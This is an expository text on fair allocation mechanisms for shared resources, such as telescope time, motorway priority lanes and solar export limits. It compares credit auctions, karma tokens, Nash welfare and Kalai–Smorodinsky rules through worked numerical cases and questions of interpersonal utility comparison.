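| Case I | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 1): 67% and 67% of ideal | (1.25, 1.25): 83% and 83% |
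| Case II | (1.5, 15) | (1, 10): 67% and 67% | (0, 20): 0% and 133% |
| Case III | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 1): 67% and 67% | (1.31, 1.44): 88% and 96% |

B exceeds 100 per cent in Case II because it takes more than its fair share. The ratio depends on the zero point. If we added 10 to B's utility in every round, with or without the item, 1 out of 1.5 would become 11 out of 11.5. The model sets utility to zero in a round without the item, so the ratio measures gains over getting nothing.

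A coin toss seems to do reasonably well with two agents. But if ten agents each need the item in a random one round out of ten, a ten-way draw does as badly as taking strict turns. If a needed round is worth 1 and the shares are equal, each agent has an ideal utility of 0.1 per round and gets 0.01.

### An auction with artificial credits

The mechanism that Gorokh and colleagues studied is a repeated first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. With one item per round it works like this:

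1. The principal hands out as many credits as there are rounds, dividing them in proportion to the fair shares.
2. In each round, the agents see their own values and bid any amount up to their remaining credits.
3. The highest bidder gets the item, and its bid disappears from its budget. (Karma mechanisms instead pass the credits on to other agents.)
4. After the last round, leftover credits are worthless.

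An agent can protect itself by bidding a fixed amount in its best rounds and nothing in the others. In Case I with 120 rounds, A and B start with 60 credits each. A bids 2 whenever its value is 3, which happens in about 60 rounds. Blocking A costs B at least 2 credits a round, so B can block at most 30 rounds. Since B doesn't know A's values, A wants only about half of the blocked rounds, which leaves it about 45 good rounds. A has enough credits to win 30 of them. A therefore gets a total utility of 30 × 3 = 90, or 0.75 per round, which is half of its ideal utility.

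Here A's budget limits it, so it would do better with a lower bid. If A bids 1.5, its credits pay for 40 rounds. B can now block 40 of the 120 rounds, which leaves about 40 good rounds open. A gets 1 per round, the same as a coin toss would have given it. The auction's guarantee is worth more when there are many agents, because the guaranteed half doesn't shrink as their number grows. In the example with ten agents, each can secure at least 0.05 per round instead of 0.01.

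An agent needs to know only its own distribution to use this strategy. The others may collude and even sacrifice their own utility to harm it.

### Requests that last several rounds

Observing an event may take several nights, so Banerjee and colleagues let each request last a number of consecutive rounds. An agent benefits only if it gets the telescope at once and keeps it for the whole period. Under the ordinary auction, an agent could reserve the telescope for a month at a negligible price in a quiet round and block everyone whose events occur during that month.

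Their remedy is a reserve price r, the least that an agent may bid per round when it asks for more than one round. An agent can work out which requests it would make without competition and bid r for those. This secures it a fraction of its ideal utility equal to the smaller of 1/r and 1 − 1/r, minus a loss that becomes negligible over many rounds. The 1/r comes from the agent's own budget, since its αT credits buy only αT/r of the αT rounds that make up its share of T rounds. The 1 − 1/r comes from everyone's budgets together, since T credits can block at most T/r rounds at a price of r. The smaller fraction is ½ at a reserve price of 2, but only ⅓ at 1.5 or 3.

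No mechanism, with or without credits, can guarantee every agent more than half of its ideal utility when requests may be long. Banerjee and colleagues prove this with identical agents who need the item rarely but for a long time. Suppose requests last ten rounds, and each of n agents, when free to ask, has a new request just often enough that it would use the item 1/n of the time if it were alone. Each agent's fair share would then cover all its requests, so the ideal utilities add up to what the item would yield if it were never idle.

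When all the agents share the item, however, many of their requests arrive while it is in use and are lost. With many agents, the chance that somebody has a request in a free round is about 9.5 per cent. The item is therefore idle for about 9.5 rounds on average between uses of 10 rounds each, so it is in use only 51 per cent of the time. The average agent gets 51 per cent of its ideal utility, so at least one agent gets no more than that. As requests get longer, this average falls towards 50 per cent.

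### Closing the gap for single-round requests

If each request lasts one round, the limit is higher. The ideal utilities of the ten agents above add up to 1, but in about 35 per cent of rounds none of them needs the item, so no mechanism can give all of them more than about 65 per cent of their ideal. For n agents who each need the item in one round in n, the limit is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is 75 per cent for two agents and falls towards 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, as n grows.

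*Online Resource Sharing* (Lin, Hall and colleagues, 2025) raises the guarantee in the first-price auction from 0.5 to 2 − √2, about 0.59. The agent still bids only in its best rounds, but it draws the amount at random. Opponents would know the exact price of blocking a fixed bid, but against a random bid they sometimes pay too much and sometimes fail to block it. The paper also shows that no strategy that uses the same bidding rule throughout can guarantee more than 0.6 in this auction.

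A guarantee against the worst possible opponents isn't enough to predict how agents will behave when the others are merely selfish. For that, we would like the cautious strategy to be an equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. This can fail under dynamic max-min fairness, which *Beyond Worst-Case Online Allocation via Dynamic Max-min Fairness* (2023) analyses. The mechanism gives the item to whichever requesting agent has won least often relative to its share, and guarantees each agent half of its ideal utility. But even with two agents, there may be no equilibrium in which each requests the item whenever its value exceeds some fixed threshold.

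Lin, Banerjee and colleagues found a mechanism with both properties in *Robust Equilibria in Shared Resource Allocation via Strengthening Border's Theorem* (2025). Each agent gets about as many tokens as its share of the rounds, and spends one each time it asks for the item, whether or not it wins. If several agents ask, the principal draws the winner with probabilities that depend on who asked. When everyone else asks in the rounds when they value the item most, each of an agent's requests has the same chance of success, so the agent should do the same.

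With two agents and equal shares, the draw is a coin toss. In Case I, A asks whenever its value is 3. B asks in half of those rounds and wins half of the contested ones, so A succeeds 75 per cent of the time and gets 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 per round. This is more than the 1 it would get from a coin toss in every round, but less than 1.25, because nobody gets the item when both values are low. A can't do worse if B tries to hurt it, since B has no more tokens than before and doesn't know when to use them. If the shares are ¼ and ¾, the agent with the smaller share wins three quarters of the contested rounds, which gives both agents the same fraction of their ideal utility, about 81 per cent.

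With more agents, the mechanism gives each agent at least 1 − 1/e of its ideal utility in equilibrium, and at least half of it regardless of what the others do. In the worst case, no principal could guarantee every agent more than 1 − 1/e, even one who sees everyone's values.

*Robust Resource Allocation via Competitive Subsidies* (Lin, Fikioris and colleagues, 2025) raised the second figure. Its agents also either ask or don't, and a random one of those who asked wins, but only the winner pays. If k agents asked, the winner pays 8/3 × k/(k + 1) credits, which is 1.33 credits when one agent asked and 2 when three did. An agent that asks in its best rounds secures at least 0.625 of its ideal utility. Lin and colleagues searched numerically for a better payment rule of this type and found none.

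At these prices the strategy isn't an equilibrium, because if everyone follows it, the agents have credits left at the end and each would gain by requesting more often. Lin and colleagues therefore raise the payments by about 2 per cent and require a minimum number of requests. Without the minimum, an agent could request less often so that the others face less competition for each round, pay more and run out of credits early. With both changes, the strategy is an equilibrium that yields 1 − 1/e of ideal utility, and it still guarantees about 0.61 of ideal utility against hostile opponents.

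Csóka (2026), in *A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction*, returned to the ordinary auction and let the agent adjust its bids to the credits and rounds that remain. Opponents who outbid the agent use up their credits, so its share of the remaining credits rises and it can win more later. Over many rounds, the agent can secure a "fair floor" whatever the others do. With equal shares, the floor is what the agent would get if the others all had its distribution and the highest value always won. It is 1.25 for both agents in Case I, 12.5 for B in Case II and 1.375 for B in Case III.

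*Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* (Csóka, 2025) draws on a bound which implies that the fair floor is always at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of ideal utility. No mechanism can promise every agent a larger fraction for every distribution, so in a long auction no further improvement is possible on this measure.

### From one agent's fraction to total welfare

If all n agents have the same distribution and equal shares, a guarantee for each agent is also a guarantee for total utility. Suppose the principal uses the rule with the highest total and draws the agents' roles at random, as in the argument about swapping names. Each agent then gets the item in at most 1/n of the rounds, so its utility is at most its ideal utility v*, and the total is at most n × v*. A mechanism that gives each agent at least half of v* therefore achieves at least half of the highest possible total.

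This bound is usually loose. In Case I it is 2 × 1.5 = 3, but the highest possible total is 2.5, because both agents have a high value in a quarter of the rounds and only one of them can win. A mechanism that gives each agent half of its ideal utility yields a total of 1.5, which is 60 per cent of the true maximum. With many agents who each need one round in n, the bound is 1 and the true maximum is about 0.63, so giving every agent half of its ideal utility achieves about 79 per cent of the maximum.

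When distributions differ, giving each agent a certain fraction of its ideal utility does not guarantee the same fraction of the maximum total. In Case II the ideal utilities add up to 1.5 + 15 = 16.5, but giving B every round yields 20, so the sum of ideal utilities is no longer an upper limit on the total. The gap can be much larger with more agents. Suppose ten agents have equal shares, and each values every round equally, nine of them at 1 and the tenth at 1,000. Strict turns give every agent 100 per cent of its ideal utility but yield a total of only 100.9 per round, while the principal could have had 1,000 by giving the tenth agent every round.

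As in Case II, whether that result is bad depends on whether the tenth agent has more at stake or only reports on a larger scale. For this reason, Lin, Fikioris and colleagues call total value "ill-defined" in this setting.

A principal who does trust the numbers can use them to set the fair shares. Lin, Banerjee and colleagues note that someone who knows the distributions can choose the shares that maximise the sum of ideal utilities. In Case II, any extra share is worth at least 10 per round to B and at most 3 to A, so the sum is highest when B gets a share of 1 and A gets nothing.

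### Where comparisons remain

A statement such as "A can secure 59 per cent of its ideal utility" doesn't compare A with other agents, and neither does a list of such statements, one for each agent. Each statement stays true if we change any agent's unit of utility. To that extent, a mechanism can be judged agent by agent.

These guarantees, however, depend on the fair shares. If A's share in Case I were ¾ and B's were ¼, their ideal utilities would be 1.75 and 0.75, and half of the ideal would be 0.875 for A and 0.375 for B. Banerjee and colleagues take the shares as given from outside the mechanism and say that they reflect each agent's priority or importance. So the principal has to decide whether A and B have equal claims, which on Baccelli's account is a comparison of personal data other than welfare. This judgement may be easier to defend than one about satisfaction, since a research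 group can point to what it paid towards the telescope.

Equal fractions of ideal utility do not mean equal welfare either. Suppose C values every round at 1, D values a quarter of the rounds at 1 and the rest at 0, and both have a share of ½. Even if we know their units are the same, 100 per cent of ideal utility gives C half of what it wants and D everything it wants. Fair floors can also differ between agents with equal shares and the same average value. In an example from Csóka's 2025 paper, three agents have equal shares and values that average 8. The first agent's values are spread evenly between 2 and 14, the second's are spread evenly between 5 and 11, and the third's are always 8. Their floors are 3.67, 3.17 and 2.67 per round, because an agent whose values vary more gains more from choosing its rounds.

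Even without equating these fractions with welfare, a principal who uses them to choose between efficient allocations must compare one agent's fraction with another's. In Case III, the principal could give A every round except those worth 5 to B, which yields (1.5, 1.25), or 100 and 83 per cent of ideal utility. If B also gets a third of the rounds in which both values are low, the result is (1.375, 1.375), or 92 per cent each. Both allocations are Pareto efficient. Someone who prefers the second because its lowest fraction is higher has decided that B's gain of 8 percentage points outweighs A's loss of 8. This is the same sort of comparison as in relative utilitarianism, with a different measure.

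Csóka's 2026 paper measures efficiency without this step. In a long auction, no rule for allocating the item could raise every agent's equilibrium utility by a factor of more than 1.283. Changing the unit of each agent's utility separately doesn't affect this result. But the test gives a perfect score to every Pareto-efficient allocation, including (2, 0) in Case I, where A gets the item in every round, so it can't help choose among them.

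The floors also leave part of that choice open. In the three-agent example, the best rule without money can give all the agents more than their floors. Csóka's mechanism multiplies their reported values by 0.84, 0.96 and 1 and gives the item to the agent with the highest result, as long as nobody overdraws a budget. The agents then get about 3.79, 3.26 and 2.79 per round. Other multipliers would split the surplus differently, and the principal has to choose them, just as with welfare weights.

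## Does Nash welfare avoid interpersonal comparisons?

A principal can't choose among efficient allocations using only guarantees to individual agents, but can choose using Nash welfare. Nash welfare is the product of people's gains over a benchmark, a fixed outcome that is usually one of the worst for everybody. If A gains 2 and B gains 3, Nash welfare is 6. Its ranking of outcomes doesn't depend on anyone's unit of utility, which is why Elokda and colleagues recommend it for agents whose urgency nobody can compare.

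### From bargaining to social welfare

John Nash proposed the product in 1950, in *The Bargaining Problem*. Two people can both gain by agreeing on something, and if they fail to agree they get a known fallback outcome. Nash listed four conditions for a reasonable agreement:

- No other feasible agreement is better for both people.
- If the situation is symmetric, both people gain equally.
- Changing one person's unit or zero of utility doesn't change the agreement.
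- If an agreement is the best of the available options, it remains the best when some of the other options disappear.

The fourth condition concerns the removal of options, whereas independence in Sen's sense concerns what information can be used to rank two outcomes.

Nash proved that only one solution meets all four conditions, and his proof is easy to follow in Case III of the telescope example, where A's values are 1 and 3 and B's are 1 and 5. The fallback is no observing time for anyone, and the agents' expected utilities can't add up to more than 2.75. If every pair of non-negative utilities with a sum of 2.75 or less were feasible, the situation would be symmetric, so the agreement would be (1.375, 1.375). The pairs that are actually feasible are a subset of these that includes (1.375, 1.375), so by the fourth condition it is still the agreement.

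In other problems Nash first rescales one person's utility, as the third condition allows. The solution is always the point with the largest product of gains. If we choose units that make the two gains equal at that point, no feasible pair can have a larger sum, because moving a little way towards such a pair would increase the product.

Kaneko and Nakamura (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, extended the idea from bargaining to the ranking of social states. They replaced the fallback with an "origin", one of the worst states for every individual. A bargainer's fallback is what they get if talks fail, and a strong one gives them power, so there is no particular reason to think that the resulting agreement is fair. The origin is supposed to favour nobody because it is as bad as possible for everybody.

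### Why multiply the gains?

Suppose, as in Baccelli's example, that everyone's utility is positive and has a fixed, meaningful zero, but that each person's unit is arbitrary and can be changed separately. Changing a person's unit shifts all their log utilities by the same amount. Multiplying B's utilities by ten, for example, adds about 2.3 to each of their natural logarithms. The proof that unit comparability and anonymity lead to the plain sum relied only on such shifts, so the same proof applies to the logarithms. Society must therefore rank outcomes by the sum of the logarithms, which gives the same ranking as the product because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

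The argument also works directly on the utilities. The pairs (1, 4) and (2, 2) both have a product of 4. Doubling A's utilities and halving B's turns (1, 4) into (2, 2) and (2, 2) into (4, 1). If (1, 4) ranked above (2, 2), then (2, 2) would rank above (4, 1). But (4, 1) ties with (1, 4) by anonymity, so (2, 2) would also rank above (1, 4), a contradiction. Assuming that (2, 2) ranks higher leads to a contradiction in the same way, so the two pairs tie.

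Without anonymity, the result is a weighted product, whose exponents act like the weights in a weighted sum. For example, if doubling A's utility offsets cutting B's to a quarter, society ranks outcomes by A's utility squared times B's utility. The argument allows an exponent of zero for everyone except A, which would make A a dictator. Anonymity rules this out by making the exponents equal.

### What the benchmark adds

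If the zero points are arbitrary too, the product of utilities no longer works, and only dictatorial rules are left. Shilov and colleagues recover the product by weakening independence. Their condition, partial independence, lets the ranking of x and y depend on people's utilities at x, y and one fixed benchmark outcome, but not at any other outcome. Together with non-comparability and the Pareto condition, this leads to the weighted product of gains over the benchmark, provided that no outcome is worse for anyone than the benchmark. Later work traces the condition to Roberts's 1980 paper on comparability.

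One extra outcome is enough because it makes proportions meaningful. Ann's utilities for tea, coffee and water were 3, 2 and 1, and the numbers 33, 23 and 13 represented the same preferences. If water is the benchmark, the gain from tea is twice the gain from coffee on either scale.

The theorem of Shilov and colleagues replaces independence with partial independence, and Hall and colleagues agree that the designer has to relax independence. Elokda and colleagues cite Shilov and colleagues but write that Nash welfare, given a benchmark, satisfies the Pareto condition, independence and non-comparability. Case III shows why it doesn't satisfy independence. With a benchmark of (0, 0), the product is 1.89 for (1.375, 1.375) and 1.875 for (1.5, 1.25), so the first pair ranks higher. If A's benchmark utility is 0.5 instead, A's gains are 0.875 and 1, the products are 1.20 and 1.25, and the second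 pair ranks higher. Nobody's utility at either allocation has changed, so the ranking violates independence in Sen's sense.

The stronger description still holds if we treat gains over the benchmark as the utilities. Independence is then satisfied, because the ranking of x and y depends only on the gains at x and y. But this fixes everyone's zero, so full non-comparability no longer holds. Either way, the benchmark adds information that Arrow's and Sen's conditions exclude.

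### The telescope

If the benchmark is never getting the telescope, maximising Nash welfare gives utilities of (1.25, 1.25) in Case I and (1.25, 12.5) in Case II. The physical allocation is the same in both cases. An agent with its own high value gets the telescope over an agent with its own low value, and a coin toss settles ties. Giving B the telescope every round maximises the sum of utilities in Case II, but its Nash welfare is zero because A gains nothing.

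The next table covers Case III. In each row, B gets either every round that it values at 5 or all of those except the ones that A values at 3. B also gets the stated share of the rounds in which both values are low.

| B's rounds in Case III | Utilities (A, B) | Product, benchmark (0, 0) | Product, benchmark (0.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of 5, unless A's is 3 | (1.875, 0.625) | 1.17 | 0.86 |
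| Value of 5 | (1.5, 1.25) | 1.875 | 1.25 |
| Value of 5, and a third of low ties | (1.375, 1.375) | 1.89 | 1.20 |
| Value of 5, and all low ties | (1.125, 1.625) | 1.83 | 1.02 |

A's benchmark of 0.5 could come from an old agreement that reserves a random quarter of the rounds for A, whose average value is 2, and none for B. Under Nash welfare, A can turn that agreement into a permanent advantage. The best allocation moves from (1.375, 1.375) to (1.5, 1.25), and B loses all the rounds in which both values are low.

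The allocation that maximises Nash welfare depends on which gains are multiplied. In any single round one agent gets nothing, so the product of the realised gains is always zero. If we multiply expected gains within a single round, after the values are known, a round worth 3 to A and 1 to B yields 3p × (1 − p), where p is A's chance of winning. This is largest at p = ½, whatever the two values are. Elokda and colleagues suspect that Nash welfare has attracted relatively little attention partly because maximising it so often means allocating a single item at random. The product of the agents' long-run average gains does respond to urgency, because an agent can then give up some rounds in exchange for others.

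### Karma mechanisms

To maximise the product directly, a principal would need to know every agent's valuation distribution. Elokda and colleagues look for a mechanism that reaches the same allocation without this knowledge. Their main example is a motorway with a few priority lanes:

1. Each driver holds karma tokens, which nobody can buy or sell.
2. Every day, drivers bid tokens for a place in the priority lanes.
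3. The highest bidders get the places, up to the number of cars that the lanes can carry freely, and each pays the lowest winning bid.
4. At the end of the day, the mechanism shares out all the tokens paid, either equally or in proportion to the drivers' access rights.

Drivers who stay out of the priority lanes on a quiet day collect karma tokens for a day when they are in a hurry. Unlike credits in an ordinary artificial-credit auction, karma doesn't run out, so a driver who bids badly for a week can recover.

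A two-day example shows the incentive to wait. Each driver has one token to use on either day, the lanes have room for half the drivers, and each driver is equally likely to be in a hurry or not on each day. Suppose a driver isn't in a hurry on the first day and nobody else is bidding. Using the token now brings the low value for certain. Waiting brings a place on the second day with probability ½, since everybody else will bid then, and the expected value of that place is the average of the high and low values. Waiting is therefore better if the high value is more than three times the low one. Elokda and colleagues show that honest bidding on the first day is then best whatever the others do. For smaller ratios it is still best if the others bid honestly.

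With many drivers, the price of a place stabilizes, and each driver buys places on their most urgent days until their average spending equals their average receipts. The scale of a driver's urgency has no effect on these choices. If there is only one kind of place and all drivers have equal rights, they all end up with the same number of places.

Elokda and colleagues prove that an allocation that maximises long-run Nash welfare is an equilibrium of the karma mechanism if the problem is "Nash-balanced". In general, this means that the limit of one place per driver per day burdens each driver in the Nash calculation in proportion to the driver's access rights. With one kind of place, it means that the Nash solution gives everybody exactly a fair share of the places, as the equilibrium does.

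The condition can hold when distributions differ. Suppose half the drivers have A's distribution from Case III, half have B's, and there is room for half of all drivers each day. In equilibrium, A's type drives in the priority lanes on all its high-value days, and B's type does so on its high-value days and a third of its other days. Both types get 1.5 per day, and no other allocation has a higher product.

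It can also fail. Suppose half the drivers are steady and value a place at 1 every day, while the other half are bursty and value it at 9 on a quarter of days and at 1 on the rest. Karma gives everybody a place on half the days, so steady drivers average 0.5 per day and bursty drivers 2.5, with a product of 1.25. The Nash solution gives bursty drivers a place only on their urgent days and steady drivers a place on three quarters of days, which raises the product to 1.69 (0.75 times 2.25). But if a principal asked drivers for their distributions and imposed this solution, bursty drivers would have a reason to lie. One who claimed to be in a hurry on half of all days would get a place on half of them and gain 0.25 per day. Ignoring the scale of people's urgency therefore removes the incentive to exaggerate it, but not the incentive to misreport how often urgent days come.

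The theorem has other limits. An equilibrium may not exist. If a few users want only an unpopular resource, for instance, they may always be able to afford it while their tokens pile up. The theorem also shows only that the Nash allocation is an equilibrium. Proving that every equilibrium maximises Nash welfare requires a second condition much like the first. Elokda and colleagues argue that the balance condition isn't severely restrictive, but there is still no full description of the problems that satisfy it.

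It always holds if places are so scarce that they go only to people at their most urgent, none of whom is certain to get one. Their worked example is of this kind. In it, 9,000 drivers use a motorway during a morning rush hour of ten quarter-hour intervals, and the priority lanes have room for 180 cars in each interval. All the drivers would like to leave at nine o'clock. They belong to four groups that have the same average urgency of 2 but differ in how their urgency varies. Under long-run Nash welfare, drivers with an urgency of 9 on one day in eight give up most of their share of most intervals and get more places in the two best ones. Drivers with a constant urgency of 2 give up some of the most popular places and get more of the rest. A principal who maximised the sum of utilities would never admit this constant group to the priority lanes, because enough other drivers always have a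 higher urgency.

There is less evidence from outside the model. Elokda and colleagues call the tests of karma with human subjects preliminary, and think that most people would need software to bid for them. The closest thing to a working karma economy is Feeding America's system for distributing donations among food banks in the United States. Food banks bid "shares" for donated food, and the system redistributes the shares each day according to how many clients each food bank serves. The food banks regard the system as fair, and on most days they use only a small part of their shares, saving the rest for when other donations are scarce. This suggests that organisations can learn to budget over time, though it doesn't show that the outcome maximises Nash welfare.

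### Measuring the cost of selfish behaviour

Engineers use the price of anarchy to measure how much a system loses when its users act selfishly. It is the highest possible welfare divided by the welfare in the worst equilibrium, so a value of 1 means no loss. They usually measure welfare by the sum of payoffs. In *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026) describe a game in which multiplying one player's payoffs by 3 changes this ratio from 3/2 to 13/8, although this gives no player a reason to behave differently.

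A prisoner's dilemma with the same ratios shows how this happens. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, and a player who defects alone gets 4 while the other gets 1. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so the equilibrium total is 4, while the highest total is 6. If we multiply player 1's payoffs by 3, the equilibrium total becomes 6 + 2 = 8, and the highest total becomes 12 + 1 = 13, when player 1 defects alone. This supposed optimum is worse for player 2 than the equilibrium.

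The ratio of products is (3 × 3)/(2 × 2) = 9/4 before the change and (9 × 3)/(6 × 2) = 9/4 after it. Cooperation would multiply each player's gain by 3/2, not 9/4. Replacing the products with geometric means, which give each of the two players an exponent of ½, makes the ratio 3/2.

Shilov and colleagues argue that without interpersonal comparability only ratios of a player's gains are meaningful. Whether a change doubles player 1's gain doesn't depend on the unit of utility, but whether it adds two units does. They also prove a bound on the loss when each player picks one of several resources that become less useful as more people use them. If the payoff falls no faster than the inverse p-th power of the load, the Nash ratio is at most 2 to the power p. For example, if doubling the load at most halves the payoff, the ratio is at most 2. The bound also covers the long-run behaviour of players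 who learn from experience, as long as they end up with no regret about any fixed alternative.

Csóka's factor of 1.283 is also unit-free, but it gives a perfect score to every efficient allocation. The Nash ratio is stricter because it measures the distance to one particular allocation, so it depends on the benchmark and exponents that determine that allocation.

The choice of measure can decide a policy. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (Shilov, He and colleagues, 2025) measures a traveller's gain as the highest cost they would accept minus the cost of their actual journey. In a small example, two travellers share a network with one congestible link, and the planner considers a toll of 4 on that link.

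| Measure of welfare | Price of anarchy without toll | Price of anarchy with toll |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of gains | 1.055 | 1.086 |
| Product of gains | 1.134 | 1.057 |
| Lowest gain | 1.143 | 1.143 |

The toll looks harmful under the sum, helpful under the product and irrelevant under the lowest gain. In a model of Zurich's roads with 14,178 trips by business travellers, commuters and leisure travellers, raising a small toll improved efficiency substantially under the sum but not under the other two measures. Under the lowest gain, no toll tested did better than none.

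### Which households should stop exporting solar power?

In sunny weather, solar panels can produce more power than a local grid can carry, so the operator has to limit what some households generate. Hall and colleagues use this problem to show how different assumptions about comparability lead to different rules for setting the limits. Suppose a household's cost is the power it loses multiplied by a factor for how much the loss matters to it. If the operator knows that the factor is the same for everybody, minimising the sum of costs gives the smallest total loss of power. Comparing only who is worst affected leads to equal losses. If the factors differ and the operator can't check them, Nash welfare applies, with a total shutdown as the benchmark. The factors drop out, and the operator maximises the product of the amounts that households may generate.

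Accepting non-comparability doesn't require accepting Nash welfare, however. In *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment*, Matt, Shilov and Bolognani (2026) accept non-comparability but reject Nash welfare, objecting that improving the grid can reduce a household's allowance.

Suppose two households could each export up to 10 kW alone. Together they can reach (7.5, 7.5) or any mixture of this with (10, 0) and (0, 10), and Nash welfare, the product of their exports, is highest at (7.5, 7.5). An upgrade then makes (10, 7) possible, along with any mixture of it and (0, 10). Nash welfare is now highest at (10, 7), so the second household's allowance falls from 7.5 to 7 kW. Its loss of about 7 per cent is outweighed by the other household's gain of a third. Matt and colleagues worry that such results would discourage people from investing in solar panels.

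They prefer a rule that Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975. It uses two reference outcomes, a fallback and the best that each person could hope for alone, and gives everyone the same fraction of the distance between them, making that fraction as large as possible. After the upgrade, both households get about 7.7 kW. This rule also ignores each person's unit and zero, so two rules that both avoid comparing units can lead to opposite conclusions about who should gain. Nash welfare is the unique answer only if the ranking may use only one reference outcome.

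Matt and colleagues then show that several rules from the engineering literature are the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule with different reference outcomes. To see how much the references matter, suppose household X could generate 10 kW and uses 4 kW, household Y could generate 5 kW and uses 1 kW, and the grid can take 5 kW from them combined. Together they may then generate 10 kW.

| Rule | Fallback (X, Y) | Best case (X, Y) | Permitted generation (X, Y) |
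|---|---|---|---|
| Same share of potential generation | (0, 0) | (10, 5) | (6.7, 3.3) |
| Same share of potential exports | (4, 1) | (10, 5) | (7, 3) |
| Same amount of exports | (4, 1) | Own use plus a common allowance | (6.5, 3.5) |
| Same amount of lost generation | Potential minus a common loss | (10, 5) | (7.5, 2.5) |
| Nash welfare | (0, 0) | Not needed | (5, 5) |
| Nash welfare | (4, 1) | Not needed | (6.5, 3.5) |

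Setting the fallback at (4, 1) instead of (0, 0) treats the use of one's own solar power as a right. Under Nash welfare, this choice moves 1.5 kW from Y to X, so here too the principal is deciding who is entitled to what.

In a real network, location also matters. Matt and colleagues simulated 24 hours on a small grid in the Swiss municipality of Walenstadt, with five households and a decision every 15 minutes. Maximising either total generation or the product of exports cut households back unequally, depending on their electrical distance from the substation. The rule that equalises export shares avoided this by construction.

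### Benchmarks, exponents and percentages

Hall and colleagues think that engineers can usually find a sensible benchmark, such as minimal service or the policy that applies when a system fails. But several outcomes may be terrible for everybody, and the choice between them matters. In Case III, the benchmark could be never getting the telescope or closing both research groups. Suppose closure would be 100 units worse than no observing time for A and 1,000 units worse for B, each on its own scale. With closure as the benchmark, giving A every round yields a Nash product of 102 × 1,000 = 102,000, compared with about 101,514 for the allocation (1.375, 1.375). No allocation yields more than 102,000, and B gets nothing because B would have suffered more from closure.

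This happens whenever the benchmark is far away. The product then ranks nearby outcomes almost exactly as a weighted sum does, with each person's weight inversely proportional to their distance from the benchmark. In the example, one of A's units counts as much as about ten of B's. The same caution applies to the Zurich study, which assumes that travellers have no convenient alternative to the road and would accept very high costs before staying at home.

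Elokda and colleagues admit that a benchmark may contain injustices, which persist in the Nash solution. For example, drivers who live far from the city may already spend longer in traffic. A principal could correct for this by giving these drivers larger exponents, but Elokda and colleagues point out that calling a benchmark unfair requires interpersonal comparisons.

Choosing the exponents requires deciding whose claim is stronger. In Case I, if A's exponent is 2 and B's is 1, the solution moves from (1.25, 1.25) to about (1.67, 0.83). Hall and colleagues suggest that exponents could reflect ownership, investment, access rights or the number of people an agent represents. Most of these are facts one can check, like the grounds for fair shares in an artificial-credit auction.

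Even with the benchmark and exponents settled, one can object that comparing proportional gains is itself an interpersonal comparison. Moving from (1.5, 1.25) to (1.375, 1.375) in Case III lowers A's gain by 8.3 per cent and raises B's by 10 per cent. Elokda and colleagues say that the benchmark permits trade-offs between people without comparisons between them, because each percentage compares an agent only with itself. Each percentage does, but Nash welfare recommends the move because B's 10 per cent outweighs A's 8.3 per cent, and that compares the two agents just as comparing fractions of ideal utility does.

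A supporter can reply that the rule was never meant to measure how much people's gains matter to them. Shilov and colleagues note that limits on comparability may express a view of fairness about what information a decision should consider. A town might decide that a driver's general level of urgency is private and that only changes in it should affect who gets a place. This position is coherent and works well for commuters with equal claims to the road, but it is harder to defend when stakes plainly differ. Elokda and colleagues would allow emergency carers a larger exponent than other drivers, and it is difficult to justify this without comparing the worth of the carers' journeys with that of everyone else's.

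## Can different agents' utilities be put on one scale?

A principal who believes that some agents have more at stake than others needs a scale to measure how much more. Every proposed scale treats some change, such as an extra pound or a slightly better chance of one's favourite outcome, as worth the same to everybody. The proposals differ in which change they use, and in the telescope example that choice determines who gets most of the contested rounds.

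### Money

Money puts agents' utilities on a common scale if utility is linear in money, with an extra pound always raising any agent's utility by one unit. The most an agent would pay for a round then equals the utility it gains from the round. In Case II, A would pay £1 or £3 for a round and B would pay £10 or £30. B's willingness to pay distinguishes Case II from Case I, but B's choices that don't involve money cannot.

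Payments also change which allocations are efficient. A coin toss in every round yields (1, 10). If B instead takes every round and pays A £5 each time, the result is (5, 15), which is better for both agents. Unless B runs out of money, every Pareto-efficient arrangement in Case II gives B all the rounds, so the agents can disagree only about the payment.

All this depends on a pound being worth the same to both agents. If B has a wealthy sponsor and an extra pound does A ten times as much good as it does B, then A's £1 and £3 represent as much welfare as B's £10 and £30, and the agents' stakes are the same as in Case I.

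Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers (2023), in *Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms*, keep the pound as the unit but give each person a welfare weight, the social value of giving that person one more pound. The designer of the mechanism can't observe these weights. Asking wouldn't help, because everybody would claim to expect a low income if that got them better terms. The designer can observe a label, such as an income band, and can learn people's willingness to pay from what they buy. From these the designer estimates the average weight of people who share a label and a willingness to pay.

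Suppose half of a population would pay £1 for a good, the other half would pay £3, and there is enough for three quarters of the population. The people who would pay only £1 are mostly poor, and the designer estimates their average weight at 5 and the others' at 1. The designer shares out revenue equally, so a pound of revenue is worth 3. The table compares three rules.

| Rule | Gain to a person who would pay £1 | Gain to a person who would pay £3 | Revenue per head | Weighted total per head |
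|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell at £1, the price that clears the market | £0 | £2 | £0.75 | 3.25 |
| Free lottery for everybody | £0.75 | £2.25 | £0 | 3.00 |
| Either buy at £1.40 or take a free ticket that wins half the time | £0.50 | £1.60 | £0.70 | 4.15 |

Under the third rule, people who would pay £3 prefer to buy, since a free ticket is worth only £1.50 to them, and the others take the free ticket. People's choices therefore direct the help to those who are probably poor, and the rule does better than both the market and the lottery. If everyone had a weight of 3, it would only do as well as the market.

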